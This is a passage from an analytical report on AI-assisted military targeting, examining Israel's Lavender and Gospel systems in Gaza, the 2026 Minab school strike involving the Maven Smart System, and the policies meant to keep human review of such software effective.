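Accounts also differ on how people checked Gospel's proposals. The military says that researchers examined them, followed by operational and legal teams. An insider quoted by +972 Magazine, and later by Nadibaidze and colleagues, said that staff had no time to look deeply into a target because their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Reviewers reportedly worked from a checklist, which may work better for a rocket launcher than for a dual-use building whose occupants change from week to week.

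### The account of the 20-second check

In earlier wars, before officers proposed killing someone at home, they confirmed the person's rank, found the address and established when the person was there. This took a long time for each target, but it was manageable for a few dozen senior commanders. After 7 October, according to the six intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, the military made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, and it did not know who most of the junior members were.

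Four of the officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people. One of them, whom the magazine calls B., said this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold. The figure doesn't show how many people officers reviewed or how many the air force attacked.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had correctly identified 90 per cent of them. The military then approved Lavender's lists for general use. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone, and they were to treat its output essentially as an order. They still checked the person's sex, since the armed groups have no women fighters. B. said that listening to the person's voice was enough for this check. He felt he had "zero added value as a human,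 apart from being a stamp of approval".

B. also said his unit lowered the threshold on days without enough targets because superiors were shouting for more. Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative when the pace of attacks dropped.

These officers all spoke anonymously, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims. Their accounts also differ on timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, which would mean it ended at about the time others said the military approved the lists. Another said that everyone Lavender had marked was entered into the tracking system a few weeks later. If the bombing stopped early, the 20-second check may have covered far fewer than 37,000 people.

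### The military's denials

The Israeli military had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to the AI Incident Database. After the Lavender report, the Israel Defense Forces, or IDF, sent a detailed reply to the Guardian, which had also covered the officers' claims. A longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, followed from the IDF (2024) in June, and the military last updated it in October 2026. Between them, the two documents make these claims:

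- The military uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.
- Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack.
- Gospel suggests objects that an analyst might look into, and neither tool selects targets or may be the only basis for identifying one.
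- A trained analyst must examine each proposed target independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it.
- An operational commander decides whether to strike. Procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and forbid approving strikes by category.
- The military does not strike when it expects excessive civilian harm, and most of the munitions it uses are precision-guided.
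- The tools make analysis more accurate and reduce the risk of error.
- There was no policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Most of this describes what the rules require. The officers complain that superiors waived or shortened the checks during the war, and a written procedure can't show whether anyone followed it. Review times would be better evidence, but neither document gives them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims without access to the systems.

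Only the first denial concerns what the software does. +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the artificial intelligence centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender estimates how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. The lecturer didn't name Lavender, so the military could answer that he meant something else, but its denial covers any such system. He did agree with the military that people make the final decision.

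Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two sides. It notes that the military doesn't seem to deny producing targets on a large scale. In its reading, as Nadibaidze and colleagues summarise it, Lavender was meant to be a store of intelligence for looking up persons of interest, but staff may have used it to validate targets. The military's account of the tool's intended purpose and the officers' account of its use could then both be true.

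### What later reporting confirmed and corrected

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and found that the reviews varied much more. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, the military required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, and it reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

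This last detail matches the +972 Magazine account, although the two publications may have spoken to the same person. The source accepted that the military had to halve the checking in wartime, but complained that "they sometimes cut all the work".

The New York Times published its own investigation that month, drawing on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reported that the military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. Officers could now attack rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, according to GMA News' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*. Two of the +972 Magazine officers had described a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians.

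Country News reports that the military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said its forces had consistently followed the law. The military had told the Guardian that its legal policy did not change during the war. The two statements are compatible if the one to the Guardian referred only to who counts as a lawful target, which is how it reads in context.

The order came about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, so the software cannot be the reason commanders accepted more civilian deaths. But it may have given them many more occasions to apply the new limit.

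In a footnote to their 2026 study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted. Their only source is the Post's investigation, which shows that some reviews took hours, so not every review lasted 20 seconds. But the investigation also describes attacks without corroboration and checks limited to the target's sex, so it better supports calling the early reports incomplete than calling them wrong.

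The second part of the footnote is better supported, and the first reports already contained evidence for it. One officer quoted by +972 Magazine said that mistakes "were treated statistically", and B. described superiors adjusting the threshold to get more targets. Short reviews and a deliberate decision to accept errors are compatible explanations, since commanders who have accepted a 10 per cent error rate have little reason to require long reviews.

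### What a longer review would cost

If officers had reviewed all 37,000 marked people, the time required would have depended almost entirely on how carefully they checked. In the table, the 20-second figure comes from +972 Magazine, and the range from three minutes to five hours comes from the Post. The half-hour review is an assumption. The last column uses the Post's figure of about 300 soldiers in the "target factory" and assumes that each could spend eight hours a day solely on these reviews.

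| Time per review | Total for 37,000 people | Days for 300 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 0.1 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 0.8 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 7.7 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 77 |

If 10 per cent of the marks were wrong, 3,700 people on the list were not militants. Suppose that the 20-second review caught 20 per cent of these errors and the half-hour review caught 60 per cent. Both rates are invented, as nobody has published real ones. The short review would catch 740 errors and miss 2,960, while the long one would catch 2,220 and miss 1,480. The long review would take about 18,300 more hours, or about 12 hours for each of the 1,480 additional people it removed from the list, each of whom might also have had a family at home.

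Dropping the second human source can also let more mistaken marks through. If a single source would wrongly support 30 per cent of the 3,700 mistaken marks, 1,110 would pass when officers needed only one source. If they needed two sources that made their mistakes independently, only 9 per cent, or 333, would pass.

The 10 per cent error rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct, because +972 Magazine first says that the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas" but later describes the 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants, so many people had some affiliation without being fighters. If the checkers counted any of these people as correct identifications,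 more than 10 per cent of those marked were not militants.

### Why checking only for men misses most errors

Lavender reportedly confused militants with police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. If most of these people were men, checking a target's sex would not catch most of the mistakes.

Suppose, for illustration, that women made up 10 per cent of the 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants. A reviewer who could always tell a woman from a man by voice would remove 370 people and leave 3,330. Even if half of those wrongly marked were women, as in the general population, a perfect check would leave 1,850 men who were not militants. A longer check wouldn't help, because a man's voice doesn't reveal whether he fights for Hamas.

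B. said the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. The check would catch the mistake if the militant's wife had the phone, but not if his brother did. Lavender might have identified the militant correctly, in which case he would have counted as a success in the sample that produced the 90 per cent figure, even though the bomb would fall on someone else. The Post reports that some soldiers compared photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members. This could reveal that the wrong man had the phone, but the soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the people they matched were still active members.

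The estimate of civilian harm could also depend on a single measure. One soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by dividing the number of people in a district by the number who normally lived there. Analysts used the phones connected to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were present. If occupancy was 25 per cent or less, the program marked the building green, and the case could then go to a commander for a decision.

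Suppose 1,000 people normally live in the district and the mast detects 250 phones. The program shows green, and a building that usually houses 40 people appears to contain 10. If another 250 people are there without a working phone, many of them children, the true occupancy is 50 per cent and the building probably contains 20. The military replied to the Guardian that it uses various methods and sources to estimate civilian harm. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

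### Automation bias or an order to accept the output

An officer who checks only a target's sex, as ordered, is not necessarily showing automation bias, because he might do so whatever he thinks of the software.

Most of the reported evidence points to policy. Commanders made junior fighters targets, approved Lavender's lists after seeing an error rate, and reduced the number of human sources. One officer defended this by saying junior militants weren't worth the time it would take to verify them. In a later +972 Magazine article, experts in law and artificial intelligence said the deaths resulted from "concerted human decisions".

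The amount of material did not by itself rule out more careful checking. On the assumptions in the table, 300 people could have spent half an hour reviewing each person on the list and finished in about eight days, or a little over three weeks if only a third of them were free. In practice they also had to vet Gospel's suggestions, and commanders wanted new targets every day. That pressure came from the pace of bombing that commanders had chosen.

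Automation bias may still have played a part. B. said that officers checked more thoroughly at first and stopped after finding that Lavender was usually right, much as people in simulators check automation less after it has been reliable for a long time. He also trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had just lost a friend. However, the Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiments were warier of software than of human intelligence officers, although they were not working under such orders.

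The soldiers in the Gaza division who attacked without any corroboration are a stronger candidate for excessive trust. The rule still required one human source, so they apparently did less than they were ordered to. Poor training could also explain this, and a local commander may have told them to skip the check.

Senior commanders who didn't know they were relying on software were probably not doing so out of automation bias. Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from those made by people. A commander reading such a report could not have treated the algorithm's findings with extra caution, even if he knew that an internal audit had found one of the language programs less accurate than a human officer.

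The commanders who approved Lavender knew where its lists came from. Accepting a known error rate of 10 per cent is a legal and moral choice, and doesn't by itself show that they overestimated the software. But they would have overestimated it if they assumed that the same rate still held after they lowered the threshold. Suppose 20,000 people score above a high threshold and 5 per cent of them are wrongly marked. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 16 per cent are wrongly marked. The error rate for the full list of 37,000 is then about 10 per cent. When officers run out of high scorers and turn to the people they have just added, the error rate is 16 per cent rather than the 10 per cent they remember.

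## The Minab school strike of 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during lessons. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg for an investigation that the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. The US military had classified the site as military years earlier, and nobody corrected the entry after the site became a school. As far as anyone has shown, no algorithm decided that the building was military, whereas in Gaza Lavender had marked people because their records resembled those of known militants.

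### How a school kept a military label

Satellite images from 2013 show the school site and a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. Bloomberg reports that the walls and entrances were complete by about 2017. The Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the conversion to more than a decade ago. These dates may differ because the fence, the walls and the school's facilities went up at different times.

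By 2018 the change was visible in satellite images, which showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* matched the painted walls to photographs on the school's website.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database, which supplies information for targeting, still listed the site as a Guard facility. Before the war, staff at US Central Command (Centcom) fed the entry into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets. The Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list, and the Minab site became a recommended target for the first day.

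According to Aydogan (2026), CNN reported in July that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, including the data on the Guard facility beside the school. If the entry for the school site was equally old, it was probably accurate when someone wrote it.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report from June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. Pictures of that age would date from about 2019, when the painted walls were already visible, so their age would not by itself explain why the school was missed. The pictures may have been too coarse, the reported age may be approximate, or staff may have seen the building without recognising it as a school.

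The analyst's observation apparently never reached the people who chose the targets at Minab, whereas the drone crew in Uruzgan received the reports of children and disputed them. A reviewer who opened the main database would have found a Guard facility and nothing to contradict it. To discover the mistake, the reviewer would have had to look at a recent image or search for the site online.

### How many people died

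The most detailed count of the dead comes from the prosecutor in Minab. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 female teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic, for a total of 156. A United Nations fact-finding mission used the prosecutor's figures, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*. Amnesty International and the investigative outlet Drop Site News give the same totals, as WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports. The four matching totals may all come from one count.

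Other totals come from Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which relays reporting by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, and from American lawmakers in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026).

| Who gives the figure | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, UN mission, Amnesty International, Drop Site News | 156 (Drop Site: at least 156) | 120 |
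| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Press TV, November | 168 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN quoted them in July | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian Red Crescent | 175 | Not given |
| American lawmakers, October | 175 | 120 |

The figure 168 appears once as the total death toll and once as the number of children killed. Someone may have mistaken the total for a count of children, and others repeated it. In late November, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, still spoke of 168 murdered children, although the Al-Ahed News article that quotes him, *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*, gives the number as 120. Bloomberg calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of this century for children, and even the lowest of these counts would not obviously change that.

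### A change of use

The school was a civilian object and, on the published evidence, had no military use at the time, so it was not a dual-use object. Some pupils were children of Guard officers at the base, but they were still civilians. Reviewers needed to find out that the site's use had changed. There was no military value for them to weigh against the harm to the pupils.

Even with the school correctly labelled, anyone planning to attack the Guard buildings next door would have had to estimate what the blasts would do to hundreds of children. A New York Times analysis that Pan-African News Wire (2026) republished found that precision strikes had hit at least six of those buildings as well as the school. Planners could have considered striking at night, as planners normally did with known dual-use sites in Iraq in 1991. Nobody would have thought of this as a precaution for pupils if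 the database contained no school.

The same analysis makes a stray missile unlikely. Four of the Guard buildings were in ruins, and two others had impact points in the middle of their roofs, so the weapons seem to have hit their intended targets. Some human rights groups have concluded that the attack on the school was intentional, according to The American Prospect (2026). But accurate missiles are equally consistent with planners having mistaken the school for part of a naval base. The outdated entry and the analyst's stranded note support this explanation.

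Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Officials cited by Bloomberg describe two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Minab's mayor and Iran's education ministry say there were three strikes, according to Iran Chamber Society's *The United States of America Massacred Children and Teachers*. One father said the school phoned to tell him his daughter had survived the first strike, but that a later one killed her before he arrived. If he is right, minutes passed between the strikes. Whether anyone could have stopped the later missile depends on whether someone was watching and when the ship launched it.

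### What officials say went wrong

Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described to Bloomberg an accumulation of small decisions and several missed chances to catch the mistake. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, and American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The officials said the order left less time to finalise targets.

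In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes. The work includes judging how each target serves the aims of the operation, which is different from checking what a building is. Working faster did not necessarily make staff less careful, since they could have used the time saved to check old records.

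The number of targets did not rule out a proper check either. At 40 minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 667 hours, or three eight-hour days for 28 analysts. The Minab entry might have taken much less time, because a recent image would have shown a playground. The US government also chose when the war would begin, so any shortage of time to check a fixed site was partly a result of its own deadline.

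The analysts updated some records before the attack. According to Aydogan's summary of the CNN report, they started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed locations until later. That order makes sense for tracking locations, because a missile launcher may have moved since the previous day. But checking objects according to how often they move tends to leave other errors uncorrected, such as a failure to record that a building has become a school.

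Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the strikes despite warnings in the Pentagon's targeting systems that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

### Whether the two accounts fit together

Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on the artificial intelligence in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, but that no alert came. It isn't clear why they expected Maven to do this. Bloomberg's account seems at first to conflict with CNN's, in which commanders saw alerts and overrode them.

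The two accounts could describe different systems. Straight Arrow News traces the old intelligence to two databases, the Modernized Integrated Database and the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, a newer platform with AI that is due to replace it. A warning to re-check the site, attached to a record in one of these databases, might not have appeared when staff opened the same target in Maven. Aydogan places the warnings in the Pentagon's "target-development platform" but does not name it, and if that platform was Maven, this explanation is wrong.

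The accounts could also concern different kinds of alert. A program can warn that a record is five years old by comparing two dates, but it must find new evidence and connect it with the old entry to warn that the site now has a playground. Staff might have received the first kind of warning and trusted Maven to provide the second if anything was really wrong.

The first kind is easy to ignore when many records are old. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 records carry an age warning and six of those 600 sites have changed from military to civilian use. Checking all 600 at 40 minutes each would take 400 hours. A commander who overrides every warning will be right 594 times, and the warning on the school will look the same as the warning on a barracks. Commanders could therefore come to treat the warnings as a formality.

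The two accounts may also refer to different people. CNN's sources blame senior commanders, who approve targets, while Bloomberg's officials refer to "some" personnel, who could be analysts or planners. A commander might override a warning about old information, believing his staff had checked the site, while the staff believed Maven had.

The accounts are therefore compatible, but they describe different mistakes. Waiting for an alert that never comes is an error of omission, and it fits automation bias if the staff had no good reason to expect the alert. Overriding a visible warning to save time is a decision to accept a risk, whatever the commander thinks of the software. The same person could hardly have made both mistakes about the same warning. Three facts would show which mistake did more to cause the strike: whether the Minab entry carried a warning, whether Maven displayed it, and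 who opened the entry before the attack. CNN's sources imply that the entry carried a warning, but the reported warnings concern "some" records.

All these sources are anonymous, and they may have reasons to emphasise one failure over another. For example, officers who approved the list might prefer to blame a program.

### The civilian-harm reviewers

The Biden administration built up a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Its staff mapped schools, hospitals and other civilian sites, estimated who would be there, and suggested less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. According to ProPublica, Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist who became a senior adviser to the programme, wondered after Minab whether the outcome might have been different.

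Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the programme. The reported numbers are broadly consistent:

| | Before | After | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | About 200 | Cut by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 | ProPublica, Bloomberg |
| Centcom's team | 10 | 1 | Bloomberg, CNN, ProPublica |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Over 30 | 7 | The lawmakers' October letter |

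ProPublica adds that Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign, according to Straight Arrow News.

Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The team's review had become routine but was not compulsory. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg attributed its absence to a shortage of staff and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Given that decision, the site might have gone unreviewed even if the team had kept all ten people.

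The officials said it was unclear whether the missing checks would have been enough to catch the error. Ten people spending 40 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need more than eight working days, so on short notice a full team would have had to choose which sites to examine. They might have skipped one labelled as a naval facility. But people mapping the civilian places around a base would have been looking for schools, and this one had a website. They would have started from the town, so their search would not have depended on the target entry being right. One person could have done this for very few targets, so the cuts probably reduced the chance of catching the error.

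### What would have gone wrong without AI

Most of the reported failures do not require artificial intelligence.

| Reported failure | Could it happen without AI? |
|---|---|
| Nobody corrected the database entry | Yes |
| The 2019 note stayed in an unconnected system | Yes |
| Political leaders wanted a huge attack quickly | Yes, though producing the list would have taken longer |
| Commanders overrode warnings that records were old | Yes |
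| No civilian-harm specialist examined the site | Yes |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale information | No |

Officers in earlier wars also relied on databases that may have been out of date, as the coalition's assessors did in the case of the hospital in west Mosul. The Guard's navy was a high priority for Centcom whatever software its staff used, so planners working by hand could well have chosen the Minab site on the first day too.

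The table does not show how much each failure mattered. Without Maven, Centcom would have needed more people or time to prepare so many targets, or would have had to accept a shorter list. Any of these could have given someone another chance to open the file. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that forces use such systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. Other former officials told Newsweek that the systems largely worked as programmed and that people may not have kept up. That could be true of Minab, because a program that ranks targets correctly will still recommend the wrong building if the entry it uses is wrong.

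Maven's handling of the target is weak evidence against the system. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If so, Maven would have handled nearly every target, whether or not the target was correct. Comparing the error rates of Maven's targets and manually prepared ones would be a better test, but there may be too few manual ones to compare.

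Some coverage goes further than the evidence. NDTV presents overreliance on AI as the cause of the tragedy, while officials cited by Bloomberg named it as one of several causes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Commercial AI models marked the Minab school as a target in the Vals tests, which shows that models can make this error, but the Pentagon's mistake had an older source.

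On the available evidence, software did not create the error. It probably made it easier to add an unchecked entry to a list quickly, and gave some staff reason to think someone or something had already checked it.

### What Palantir and the Pentagon say

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts supported its position on the data, saying that the government keeps primary responsibility for the information that goes into Maven. But they also said that people who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract's terms.

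Palantir's denial is therefore consistent with Bloomberg's account. If the contract did not require Maven to find outdated records, the software could have worked as agreed while staff relied on a check it never made. The denial does not explain why staff thought Maven made that check. They might have misunderstood a display, heard an exaggerated description in training, or assumed that a program drawing on more than 150 data sources would detect contradictions among them. The 2019 note may not have been among those sources. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work.

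The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first said that Iran had carried out the strike, but a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible, according to WBOI. On 14 July Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

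The administration usually replies that the United States does not target civilians. On 10 November Hegseth called the accusation that it does "a lie" and "a slander", according to RedState's *Hegseth Calls Impeachment 'All Politics'* (2026). This addresses the claim that American forces knowingly attacked a school, but not the charge that they failed to find out that it was one. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that humans make the final decision on what to strike and when. This may well be true of Minab too, but in September witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

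### Whether the checks were legally enough

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation" to do everything feasible to verify the target at Minab, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd on the same day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* explains that the mission's report is not binding. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a court needs to convict.

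A week after the attack, Human Rights Watch (2026) called it unlawful and asked for a war crimes investigation. Amnesty International likewise said that the United States had not taken all feasible precautions, and added that Iran should, where feasible, move civilians away from military sites. A government that leaves a school beside a base may be at fault, but the attacker must still verify its target.

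In defence of the American side, the law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, and an honest and reasonable mistake about a building is not a crime. Centcom wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a delay could have led to American deaths. A commander with a thousand targets has to rely on the intelligence database to some extent.

That argument is weak for this site because the location was fixed, its appearance had been public for about eight years, and a recent commercial image would have been quick and inexpensive to obtain. An old entry can justify a decision only if there was reason to think it was still correct. The analyst's note further weakens the argument for the United States as a state, because its own intelligence staff had recorded the change. The note does less to weaken the argument for an individual officer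 who had no access to it and didn't know it existed.

The legal question also depends on which press account is right. If commanders saw a warning that nobody had checked the Minab entry for years but still approved the strike to save time, they knowingly took a risk with whoever was inside, and prosecutors could argue that this was recklessness. If staff believed that Maven had looked for outdated information, their mistake looks more like negligence, which usually isn't enough for a war crime. The UN mission's phrase "beyond negligence" is easier to support with CNN's account than with Bloomberg's.

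Lawyers may also dispute the word "indiscriminate", which in Additional Protocol I includes attacks not directed at a specific military objective. The missiles apparently hit the building that planners had chosen and believed was military, so the strike could be described as only a failure of verification. The counterargument is that an attacker who makes no serious effort to find out what a building is has not really directed the attack at a military objective. In March, Orenstein (2026) argued in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict itself requires the United States to learn from the strike and reform. This would require someone to publish an account of what happened.

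### Whether the Pentagon has released its report

As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the report. Its investigation began in March and was in its final stages by June, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike. If that review was meant to explain why nobody had updated the entry, the delay held up the answer that matters most for other sites in the database.

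By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, sources said that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. On 20 October, a reporter asked Hegseth what he had to say to the families. He answered, "when it's time to release it, we will", according to a transcript by Rupar (2026). On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru, citing The Atlantic, reported that the government had still not given the causes of the strike.

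The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report of the investigation within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. Under the House wording, the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished, and the committee might not publish the report. Iran says it has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik, with some cases filed and others still being registered.

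## Rules and design measures meant to keep human review effective

Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." His statement covers who approves a strike but not whether that person is in a position to refuse. American law also leaves this open. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law holds commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

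### Which texts cover decision support

Several policy texts deal with human judgement or automation bias. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI, which other states have endorsed. A United Nations expert group in Geneva has been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons, and the ICRC has made recommendations on decision support systems.

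| Text | What it asks for | Covers decision support? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with training on a weapon's limits | Only as part of a weapon | Internal Pentagon policy |
| Political Declaration, provision G | Training so that people who use or approve military AI understand its limits and can mitigate automation bias | Yes | Not legally binding |
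| UN expert group's draft, as of November 2025 | Refers to automation bias | No, only autonomous weapons | Under negotiation |
| ICRC recommendations | Time to deliberate, a second source, and the practical ability to disregard the software | Yes | Advice |

The directive does not define "appropriate". Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives a reason for leaving the word flexible. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a "false sense of security" and can make accidents more likely. For example, the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's corrections increase the risk of a crash. This is a good argument against requiring human control of everything, but a launch computer does the same well-understood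 job every time, while targeting software has to label buildings whose use can change within a week.

The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. That would include a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode. The directive does not clearly cover decision-support software such as the Maven Smart System, but the distinction between such software and weapons may not last. Janes, a defence publisher, reported in 2026 that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated so that once a person approves a target, the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on with a phone or tablet. Palantir's head of UK defence told Janes that a human remains in the loop but that the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military". If one approval triggers all the later steps,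 lawyers could argue that the software has become part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

States could also extend international talks to decision support. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options: adding it to existing talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process, or taking no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of the three. Using the existing talks would save states from setting up a new forum but would add another subject on which they could disagree.

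The ICRC recommendations come closest to describing an effective review. Under them, a reviewer should be able to understand and challenge the software's output, compare it with another source, and set it aside. But they set no minimum for review time or for the share of errors reviewers must catch, so a headquarters could claim to follow them without measuring either.

Civilian rules are stricter in some respects. The European Union's AI Act will require a human to oversee software that ranks job applicants and to be aware of automation bias. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

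Congress has begun to examine the gap. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on 16 September 2026, and its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), explicitly included decision support systems. The commission, a bipartisan House body, can hold hearings but cannot pass legislation. Oliverio reported the five witnesses' doubts about human approval. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a university and two policy institutes. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was unlikely to establish how long American reviewers spend on each target.

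### Warnings about errors and responsibility

Provision G relies on training. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested a simple form of training in a hiring task, where participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Before they began, some received only general information about the system, some were told about its possible errors, and some were told that they were responsible for the decision.

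Participants who had been warned about errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly. To the researchers' surprise, those who had been told they were responsible did not. More checking was correlated with better choices of applicant, but this doesn't show that checking caused them. The researchers also linked the warning to better decisions, but that improvement was in participants' own ratings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a warning makes people check more than that it improves their decisions.

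Experiencing a system's errors may work better than being warned about them. In the life-support experiments, people who had seen the aid fail during training were less likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them. Patriot crews had little such practice with false alarms. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training but cannot establish one.

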